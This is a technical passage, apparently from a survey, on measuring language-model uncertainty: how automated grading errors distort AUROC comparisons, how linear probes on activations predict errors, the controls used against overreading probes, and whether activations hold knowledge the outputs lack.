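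None of the methods was accurate enough to rely on alone. With the error rate capped at 20 per cent, the models could answer 46 per cent of the questions on average using kernel language entropy, and 41 per cent using semantic entropy.

Semantic entropy also ranks in the middle in comparisons on text-only models. When humans graded the answers, it ranked fourth of seven methods for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, while stated confidence ranked first with an AUROC of 0.92. In Agnimo and colleagues' comparison, the seven scores with the highest average AUROC included the sequence log-probability but not semantic entropy.

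### Errors by automated graders

All of these rankings depend on which answers are graded as correct, and researchers usually automate the grading. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used automated grading. Only 14 of those checked the grader against human judgement.

A few grading errors can change an AUROC a lot. In the earlier example, two correct answers scored 0.9 and 0.6, two wrong ones scored 0.7 and 0.3, and the AUROC was 0.75. Suppose the grader misgrades one of the four answers. If it marks the 0.9 answer as wrong, the only remaining correct answer scores higher than one of the three wrong ones, and the AUROC drops to 0.33. If it instead marks the 0.7 answer as correct, every correct answer scores higher than the only wrong one, and the AUROC rises to 1.

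To measure the effect, the study collected human grades for four open models' answers to 300 questions. It then ranked seven uncertainty methods using those grades and using automated graders that ranged from exact string matching to language models. Grading errors tended to lower the scores of the better methods most. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence ranked first with human grades. With the least accurate graders, its average rank was 4.4 and its AUROC fell by 0.19, while the AUROC of semantic entropy rose by 0.02.

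Poor graders could also make a weak method look excellent. When humans graded Qwen2.5-7B's answers on TriviaQA, predictive entropy ranked last, with an AUROC of 0.67. With the least accurate graders, its average rank was 1.3 and its AUROC was 0.29 higher. Answer length is a likely reason. Exact matching tends to accept only short answers that repeat the reference word for word, and short answers also tend to have low entropy, so the method predicts which answers are short.

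The grading rule can affect semantic entropy's measured performance. Kuhn and colleagues normally accepted an answer if its wording overlapped enough with the reference. When they required an exact match instead, semantic entropy's AUROC on CoQA fell from 0.767 to 0.675, and its lead over length-normalised entropy fell from 0.014 to 0.002. On TriviaQA, where the reference answers are only a word or two long, the switch left its AUROC unchanged at 0.828.

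More accurate graders reduce the problem but don't remove it. Even graders whose grades closely matched people's produced noticeably different rankings of the seven methods, because the rankings depend on whether the grading mistakes fall on high-confidence or low-confidence answers. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* therefore recommends grading a sample by hand to check both how often the automated grader is right and whether its grades produce the same ranking of the uncertainty methods.

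## Reading uncertainty from activations with probes

A language model processes the whole question through every layer before it writes the first token of an answer. Researchers who study activations argue for looking for uncertainty at this point, because if the model has failed to retrieve a fact, or has retrieved two that conflict, its activations should already reflect that. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. It uses the model's internal state directly, whereas sampling measures that state indirectly, by running the model many times and comparing the results.

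Probes also take little compute, because they don't need the extra answers that sampling requires. Generating one token with a model of 7 billion parameters takes roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations, and a linear probe on an activation with 4,096 entries adds about 8,000. A probe can run before the answer begins, so a system could decline a question or look up the answer without generating anything. A probe might catch errors that sampling misses, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer may still have different activations from when it is right.

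### Building a probe

Most probes follow the same recipe:

1. Give the model a set of questions and record its activations at chosen layers and token positions.
2. Label each example, for instance 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. Set some questions aside for testing, keeping all answers to the same question together.
4. For each layer, fit a regularised logistic regression to the training activations.
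5. Choose the layer that does best on a held-out part of the training data.
6. Test that probe on the questions set aside, then on types of question absent from training.

The logistic regression turns an activation h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The weights w, one for each entry of h, and the constant b are all that the probe learns. Suppose an activation had only two entries, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a constant of −1. The weighted sum would be 1.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.1, and the probability 0.75. Training chooses the weights that minimise

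−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the label of example i. The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

Probes need regularisation because they usually have more weights than training examples. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) trained each probe on 700 questions, whereas the activations of models like those it used have thousands of entries. A linear classifier with that many weights can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so accuracy on the training questions is worthless as evidence.

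Using a linear probe means assuming that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to extract the label. This assumption held up well when Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested probes on medical statements in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC by only 0.037 on average.

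The token position a probe reads determines what it can predict. The activation at the last token of the prompt is the same whichever answer the model goes on to sample. A probe there can estimate how often the model will be right, but not whether a particular sampled answer is right. At the end of the answer, the activation also depends on what the model wrote, so a probe can estimate whether that answer is right, but only after the model has generated it.

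A probe that reads one layer assumes that no essential information is spread across several. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption by feeding the activations of all layers into a small attention network. For five models, this raised the average AUROC on the models' top-scoring answers by 0.001 to 0.025 over a linear probe on the last layer. The choice of training answers could matter far more. For Llama-7B, a linear probe trained only on top-scoring answers had an AUROC of 0.758 on randomly sampled ones, and adding sampled answers to its training data raised this to 0.888.

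Choosing the layer can also inflate the result. If an experimenter tries 16 layers on the test questions and reports the best, part of that layer's lead will be luck. *LUMOS* (2026) avoided this by selecting the layer on a separate development set, and Phillips and colleagues selected theirs by cross-validation within the training data. Mishra and colleagues reported the best layer on each test set of 200 statements, so their absolute scores are probably a little high.

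### Training on right and wrong answers

The most obvious label is correctness. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the paper that introduced P(True), Kadavath and colleagues also trained a predictor called P(IK), for "probability that I know", to estimate from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They drew 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the predictor learned to output about two thirds for that question.

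The original P(IK) is more than a probe, because Kadavath and colleagues retrained the entire model along with the added output. Its success shows that a model can learn to predict its own accuracy, but the activations may not have contained the prediction before the retraining. Later papers use the name differently. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), P(IK) is a single linear layer applied to hidden states, while in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) it is the share of 20 sampled answers that are right, with no predictor.

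The table shows the AUROC of the original P(IK) for a 52-billion-parameter model. The version in the last column was trained on the four tasks in the first four rows, so neither version was trained on the mathematics problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing last words (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
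| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

P(IK) depended on the information in the prompt as well as the difficulty of the topic. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18 per cent. It rose to 78 per cent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the predictor's training had included no such articles.

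Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only which questions are difficult. They compared two models with the same design but different pretraining data. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.48 and A's was 0.41. So P(IK) reflected some knowledge specific to each model, but not much. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that most of what such predictors learn applies to many models.

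Even a perfect P(IK) would measure how likely a model is to answer correctly, rather than whether it knows the answer. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right 74 per cent of the time if it picked an integer in that range at random. The paper credits this example to Owain Evans.

### Training on how much answers vary

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a different label, which records whether a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. For each training question, they recorded activations while the model produced its top-scoring answer, drew ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and computed the discrete semantic entropy of the ten. They then split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that kept the values in each group closest to the group's average. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3,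 1.2 and 1.6, the split falls between 0.3 and 1.2. Finally, they trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the activations, so that new questions needed no sampling.

This label requires no reference answers, so any suitable collection of questions will do. Kossen and colleagues also argue that it should be easier to predict than correctness, because variation is a property of the model while correctness depends on facts outside it. There is good reason to expect this, since at a given temperature the activations across the whole prompt fix the probability of every possible answer and therefore determine the semantic entropy exactly. Experiments must measure how much of that entropy a weighted sum of the entries in one activation vector can recover.

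Kossen and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini on short answers, and Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B on full sentences. The questions came from four datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia passages, biomedicine and real Google searches. In the short-answer tests, probes at the end of the answer distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and probes at the last token of the prompt did only slightly worse. Probes generally worked best on later layers for short answers, but more often on middle layers for full sentences. Kossen and colleagues suggest that when a model is writing a sentence, its last layers mostly work on predicting the next word.

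One of the highest scores, for probes of Llama 2 7B on the biomedical questions, was misleading. The probes did very well even in early layers, which Kossen and colleagues traced to the large number of yes-or-no questions in that set. Such questions allow few different meanings, so a probe can predict low entropy by recognising the format.

A second experiment gave better evidence that the probes detect variation itself. Kossen and colleagues paired each trivia question with a passage containing its answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probabilities of high entropy, which had been concentrated around 0.9, also fell, though it had been trained without such passages.

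Semantic entropy probes and correctness probes detected errors about equally well on familiar question sets. The semantic entropy probe's average AUROC was between 0.020 lower and 0.028 higher than the correctness probe's, depending on the model. On a question set not used to train either probe, the semantic entropy probe's AUROC was higher for every model, by 0.022 to 0.105. Neither probe detected errors as well as semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

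In 2026, Phillips and colleagues repeated the comparison on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained and tested the probes on the same question sets and read the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting errors.

| Method | TriviaQA | Biomedical | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
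| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |

The gap to sampling remained, and on familiar questions the correctness probe did at least as well as the competing method. Each test had only 150 questions per model, so differences of a few hundredths for a single model could be due to chance.

The averages don't show that a probe's training label affects which errors it can detect. A semantic entropy probe that predicted its label perfectly would still rate a wrong answer as safe if the model gave it consistently. Qwen3-4B gave many such answers on TriviaQA, where its semantic entropy was zero for a large group of right and wrong answers. The correctness probe gave answers in that group different risk scores, often higher for the wrong ones. Its AUROC for this model was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for sampled semantic entropy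 and 0.779 for the semantic entropy probe. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a much larger gap on TruthfulQA, the question set about common misconceptions, where semantic entropy from five samples scored 0.58 and correctness probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

Phillips and colleagues recommend combining the correctness probe with semantic entropy, but their results only partly support this. Adding the probe to sampled semantic entropy raised the average AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.83 to 0.84 but lowered it on the biomedical questions from 0.76 to 0.74. The combination helped more consistently when the entropy signal also came from a probe.

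### Probes on long answers

The case for probes is stronger with long answers, because sampling then takes so much computation. The method that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies needed 18 extra answers for every claim. Token probabilities take little computation but may be of little use here. In a pilot test on 200 prompts, *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that neither the probability nor the entropy of Llama-3-8B's tokens predicted whether a claim was correct better than guessing.

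A probe can run at every token while the model writes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to flag the tokens of fabricated entities, such as invented names, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on models of up to 405 billion parameters and found them competitive with methods that needed up to 100 times as much computation. Probing can therefore work on large models, although most of the detailed tests of how probes fail have used small ones.

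A probe's training examples have to resemble the errors it will be used to detect. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2024), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, labelled unsupported passages in answers based on supplied material. Models had produced some of these errors, and people had inserted others by editing reference texts. Probes trained on the inserted errors did poorly on the natural ones, and they also transferred poorly between tasks. Mishra and colleagues report that in earlier work, probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but not the other way round.

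### New tasks, new wording and realistic errors

Probes often score very well on data like their training data. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), a hidden-state probe had an average AUROC of 0.87 on such data and 0.62 on other data. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) gives results for individual pairs of tasks, using random forests instead of logistic regression to predict correctness from a middle layer of Llama 2 7B. The tasks include Winogrande, which asks which of two nouns a sentence refers to, and SQuAD, which asks about a supplied passage.

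| Training questions | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SQuAD | Tested on Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| SQuAD | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Winogrande | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The probes transferred fairly well between the two factual tasks and barely at all to or from Winogrande. If a single direction in the activations marked wrong answers in every task, all nine scores would be similar. Training on two tasks together hardly improved the score on the third. P(IK) gained much more from mixed training, but it used more varied tasks and a larger model, and its training could change the model's activations.

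When a probe fails on a new set of questions, the subject, the wording and the way the wrong answers were written may all have changed. Mishra and colleagues separated these changes using medical exam questions and four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, which was right in half the cases, and asked whether it was medically correct. They trained the probes on the activation at the end of that prompt, so the probes detected errors in the answers the researchers supplied rather than in the models' own answers.

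On textbook-style questions from MedQA, a US licensing exam, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.775. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the same questions as patient questions, clinical notes and casual internet posts. The table shows how far the average AUROC fell for each style.

| What changed | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Question set: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
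| Question set: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

Training on all four styles recovered about 0.06 of the loss on the three rewritten ones. The drop on MedMCQA is harder to explain. Rewriting 100 of its questions in MedQA's format left the AUROC unchanged at 0.56, and the combined effects of specialty and style were too small to account for the drop. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam's writers worded the wrong options, but they reached this by elimination and didn't test it directly.

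The probes also tended to reject correct statements that contained a negation. Their scores were poorly calibrated, with an average expected calibration error of 0.34, which fell to 0.14 after recalibration. On real questions posted online by members of the public, the AUROC was about 0.7 for the two larger models but 0.61 and 0.54 for the two smaller ones.

Many earlier tests used false statements that were much too easy to detect. An influential 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell took true statements from tables and swapped in random values, producing claims such as "hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues first reproduced the study's results in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). Their probe, a small neural network trained on the middle layer of Llama 2 7B, correctly classified 83 per cent of statements on topics absent from the probe's training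 data.

They then built more plausible false statements. For each true statement, they substituted every alternative value in the table, computed the probability the model assigned to each resulting sentence, and sampled from the alternatives that were nearly as probable as the truth, or more probable. They also dropped facts that the model seemed not to have learned. On these statements, accuracy was 74 per cent for probes trained on the old data and 77 per cent for probes trained on the new. Most of the original result held, so the probes weren't just detecting absurd sentences.

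Servedio and colleagues had the model answer each of a set of trivia questions ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time. The same kind of probe, trained and tested on these answers, was correct only 59 per cent of the time at its best layer, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

That result is often the more relevant one, because users need warnings about what the model writes. But the test was also harder for a reason unrelated to realism. It included about as many right answers as wrong ones for each question, so recognising difficult questions did not help a probe. The probe had to separate right and wrong answers to the same question, which most probe studies don't require.

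### Controls against overreading

A probe that detects only question difficulty can still score well at predicting whether a model's answers are right. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones right. If we pair a random right answer with a random wrong one, the right answer comes from an easy question and the wrong one from a hard question 64 per cent of the time. Another 32 per cent of pairs are ties, which count half. The probe's AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, as high as that of many published probes.

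The most common control, shuffling the labels, doesn't reveal this. The experimenter randomly reassigns the same labels among the questions and trains a new probe, whose AUROC on unseen questions should be about 0.5. A higher score points to a fault, such as test questions leaking into the training data. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to any shortcut as well as to correctness, so the new probe would score about 0.5 even if the original relied entirely on the wording of the answers. Mishra and colleagues got 0.488, which therefore doesn't support their conclusion that their probes detect correctness rather than some spurious pattern.

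Shuffling within groups is more informative. In the example above, an experimenter could shuffle the labels separately among the easy and the hard questions. Easy questions would still have 80 per cent positive labels, so a probe that detects only difficulty would score 0.80 on both the real and the shuffled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this method for probes that predict success from hidden states at different positions in a chain of thought, since success rates vary with position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was 0.263 higher than the controls' for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 higher for Llama 3.1 8B, so the real probes had learned more than position.

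The difference between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on random ones is called selectivity. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), along with a stricter kind of control. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, a control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The model's training could not have taught it these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Suppose one probe gets 90 per cent on real tags and 60 on random ones, while a larger probe gets 92 and 85. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but it can also memorise most of the random tags, so the smaller one is better evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than neural network probes of similar accuracy, which is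 one reason linear probes remain popular.

There is less agreement on how to interpret selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes a high value to mean that the activations encode the property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell sharply when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise, which makes selectivity hard to compare between models. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are not much like real language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one tag in the control.

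A text-only baseline is a classifier that gets the question, the answer or both, but no activations. If it performs as well as the probe, the experiment gives no reason to attribute the probe's accuracy to the model's internal state. The baseline matched the probe in most of the comparisons by Ghosh and colleagues. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a simple rule based on length beat both probes in all 20 runs. By contrast, a classifier using 202 surface features in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* predicted whether a model would change its answer with an AUROC of only 0.56, so superficial wording could explain little in that case.

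A fair comparison needs a strong baseline. Servedio and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the internal vectors of BERT, a small language model from 2018. It classified 54 per cent of the original true and false statements correctly, compared with 83 per cent for Llama 2. This rules out simple patterns in the wording as the explanation for Llama 2's result. But BERT also stores far fewer facts than Llama 2, so the gap may only reflect Llama 2's additional facts about cities and chemical elements, rather than any representation of its own uncertainty.

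Experimenters can also remove the shortcut from the data. *LUMOS* gives its probe exactly one right and one wrong answer to each question, so question difficulty can't help the probe tell them apart. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares answers to different questions as well as answers to the same question. Early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little across questions to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they could still separate two answers to the same question.

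Testing a probe on held-out domains can reveal shortcuts that researchers didn't anticipate. A feature of one question set, such as a yes-or-no format, will seldom correlate with the label in the same way in another set. If the probe fails on a new domain, it may have learned a shortcut from its training set, or the activations may encode uncertainty differently for each task.

### Why a decodable signal may go unused

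A probe that passes all these controls is good evidence that the activation encodes the label, in the sense that an observer can compute the label from it. Later layers of the model may not do so, and the probe's training does not take into account which combinations of entries affect those layers. A probe could therefore detect an estimate that no later layer uses, like the one imagined earlier, even though overwriting that estimate would not change any answer or refusal.

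A model may also use the information a probe reads for something other than judging its uncertainty. For example, to answer a yes-or-no question, it has to represent that the question calls for a yes or no. The probe on the biomedical questions could use this to predict low semantic entropy, even if the network contained no estimate of how much the answers would vary.

Training a probe also doesn't single out one direction that the model could be using. Mishra and colleagues built a second probe without fitting any weights, using the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect statements as the direction. It generalized across writing styles about as well as the logistic regression. Two such methods can pick different directions in the same activations and predict the label about equally well, because many entries vary together. We can't tell from their accuracy alone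 which direction affects the output, if either does.

A failed probe is weak evidence that the activations lack the information. The information might be at another layer or token position, or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. For example, if the model were uncertain exactly when two entries of the activation had opposite signs, a linear probe could do no better than chance on evenly spread data, even though checking the two signs would give the correct label every time. To find out whether the model uses a signal, a researcher has to change the activation, for example by steering, and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

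## Whether activations hold anything the outputs lack

A probe that passes its controls shows that an activation contains information about a model's errors. The outputs may also contain this information, because the model computes them from the same activations. Some researchers think that models encode knowledge about their answers that no output reveals. Others think that probes mostly recover information already in the output distribution, and that the right log-probabilities would provide nearly everything a probe finds.

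The YES and NO logits are weighted sums of the final activation, so any information they contain about the right answer is also in the activation. It follows, without any experiment, that the best possible predictor using the activation never does worse than the best possible predictor using the logits. The dispute is over how much better it does, which depends on the output it is compared with. A written answer may be a single word, and the logit margin behind it is a single number, but the full logits hold nearly all the information in the final activation.

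### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact as its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Take any method S that scores a candidate answer to a question, and pair every right candidate with every wrong one:

K = (pairs in which S scores the right answer higher) / (all pairs)

K is close to an AUROC computed within one question, except that ties count as zero. An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if the average K of some internal score exceeds that of every external score by more than chance would explain.

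One of their example questions is which company makes the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows three ways of scoring six candidate answers with Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
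| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe gives every candidate a probability below 0.5, so as a classifier it would reject all six. K depends only on the order of the candidates, and the probe orders them perfectly. P(True) gets no credit for one pair because it ties Volvo Buses and BMW Group. If ties counted half, its K would be 0.69.

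Gekhman and colleagues compared internal and external scores for candidate answers to about 1,700 questions, using Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The answer to each question was a spouse, a manufacturer, a record label or an author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1, added the reference answer if it hadn't appeared, and used a language model to grade the candidates. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activations for the question followed by a candidate answer. The external scores were the answer's probability, that probability normalised for length, and P(True).

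The probe had the highest K for every model and type of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than the best external score's, with gaps of 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. These gaps are relative, so if the best external score ranks 50 per cent of the pairs correctly, a 40 per cent gap means the probe ranks 70 per cent correctly. P(True) was always the best external score, and it was the reason for Llama's small gap. Llama's gap was considerably larger against the two scores based on the probability of generating an answer.

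On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2 per cent under stricter conditions, which included a model probability below 0.01 for the reference answer. An answer with a probability of 0.003 would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95 per cent of the time, so most of these answers must have been very improbable.

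This limits the gain from sampling more answers. Greedy decoding had an accuracy of 21.2 per cent. Picking the most probable of the 1,000 answers raised it to 22.3 per cent, and using the probe to pick raised it to 23.7 per cent. When Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, accuracy with the probe reached 32.0 per cent.

An answer that never appears in samples can still be detected from the model's other outputs. Gemma almost never generates "Volvo Buses", but when an experimenter proposes that answer and asks whether it is true, the model gives "True" a probability of 0.98. The 1,000 samples therefore show that the model can fail to generate an answer it ranks highly. The only evidence of knowledge that no output reveals is that the probe outperforms P(True).

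That lead has two possible explanations besides hidden knowledge. Some of it may come from the labels, since the probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions of the same four types, while the external scores involved no training. The definition of hidden knowledge also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and the experiment tested only three. A classifier trained on the full logits would also count as external, and it could match any linear probe on the final activation. The experiment shows that activations held more information than the three standard scores did, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

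### A verdict lost at the threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for the point at which a model's knowledge is lost. They gave models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked them to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The 600 true conclusions came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. They paired each true conclusion with a false one that differed by a single edit, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200, so it scored exactly 50 per cent.

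Villuri and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the model's activations for 29 of the structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for each structure. The probe's AUROC was 0.964. Anyone who compared the probe only with the written answers would conclude that the model knew which conclusions were valid and hid it.

But the logit margin, which needed no training, had an AUROC of 0.887. Valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones, but every margin was above zero, and the model outputs YES whenever the margin is positive. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and its invalid counterpart a margin of 2. The margins rank the two correctly, but the model outputs YES for both. Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.93, the value Villuri and colleagues fitted, changes the second output to NO. This adjustment raised the model's accuracy to 81.0 per cent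 on structures that were not used to fit the threshold.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The probe's lead nearly vanished in the larger models. The 8B model gave worse written answers than the 4B model because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoided that problem.

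Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, worked as well as fitting it to labels. Text-only access was also enough, since putting four worked examples in the prompt raised the 0.6B model's accuracy to about 81 per cent. The examples moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and barely changed the margin's AUROC. A threshold fitted on one prompt doesn't carry over well to a differently worded one, because the wording changes the offset. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93).

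The probe detected more than odd wording, since it had an AUROC of 0.897 on 73 false conclusions that used essentially the same words as the true ones in a different order. But some of its success came from plausibility. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817. The logic task therefore mixes plausibility with logical validity, and the best evidence that the model checked the conclusion against the premises comes from false conclusions that sound as natural as the true ones. When the edit swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

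### Three diagnoses for a model that answers at chance

Villuri and colleagues combine the margin and the probe to work out why a model's answers carry no information. They use "readout" for the step that turns the final activation into the logits of the answer tokens.

| Diagnosis | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | A new threshold |
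| Verdict missing from the readout | Near 0.5 | High | Access to activations |
| Verdict absent | Low | Low | Nothing that only rereads the model |

Only the middle row supports the claim that the activations hold information the outputs lack. Telling the three rows apart requires both the probe's AUROC and the margin, because AUROC alone can't separate the first two rows and the margin alone can't separate the last two.

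A model can have both a faulty threshold and a readout that loses information. The 0.6B model's main fault was its threshold, but the average valid and invalid conclusions were also only 1.72 standard deviations apart along the direction it uses for its readout, compared with 2.28 along the probe's direction. In the 4B model, both separations were 3.74.

A second task removed plausibility as a clue. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position, and the wrong positions were the true endpoints of other ants. A probe given only the proposed position scored 0.500, no better than chance. With four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which is consistent with the model computing no verdict. With two or three moves, the margin had 0.59 and the probe 0.70. This lead of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task, so a model that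 can partly solve a problem may compute a verdict that is mostly missing from its output.

One result fits none of the three rows. When the prompt asked the 4B model to answer with arbitrary letters in place of YES and NO, the margin's AUROC fell as low as 0.03. Reversing the margin's sign would give 0.97, so it held as much information as a margin that ranks almost every pair correctly. Changing the threshold would not help, because the ranking would still be backwards. The model had apparently computed the verdict and attached it to the wrong letter.

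Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Their evidence is good for claims based on a model's written answers, but it doesn't account for the gap that Gekhman and colleagues report. K compares candidates for the same question, so a bad threshold can't lower it, and neither can adding the same amount to every candidate's score. If P(True) ranks answers worse than a probe does, either P(True) must fail to capture some of the model's judgment about which answers are correct, or the probe must have gained something from its labels. Villuri and colleagues also tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on two artificial tasks.

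### How much turns on the baseline

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) scored multiple-choice answers using a direction in the activations. They computed this direction by averaging the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers over fifty labelled questions. On a new question, they chose the option whose activation lay furthest along it. Their baseline was cloze scoring, which puts each option after the question and compares the log-probabilities of the options' own words.

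Choosing answers with the direction was usually more accurate than cloze scoring. Only the direction was fitted to labelled examples, though, so its higher accuracy may come from those labels rather than from information the outputs lack.

Cloze scoring is a poor test of what the outputs hold, because it penalises a correct option for being long or unusually worded. A prompt that lists all the options and asks for a letter removes that problem and lets the model compare the options before it answers. A direction in the activations that is more accurate than cloze scoring could still be less accurate than the letter probabilities. That result would show only that the direction recovered less information than the model's own readout, not that the activations held less than the logits.

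The weakest baseline for a probe is the model's chosen answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model in every model family and benchmark tested. This could reflect knowledge that never reaches the logits, but a bias toward option A would produce the same result, and correcting the logits for that bias would be enough to close the gap.

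Probes often do only slightly better than a good confidence score, or do worse. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested probes on models that write code. For DiffuCoder, which fills in many positions over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right, a probe had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which does write from left to right, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the log-probability of the code.

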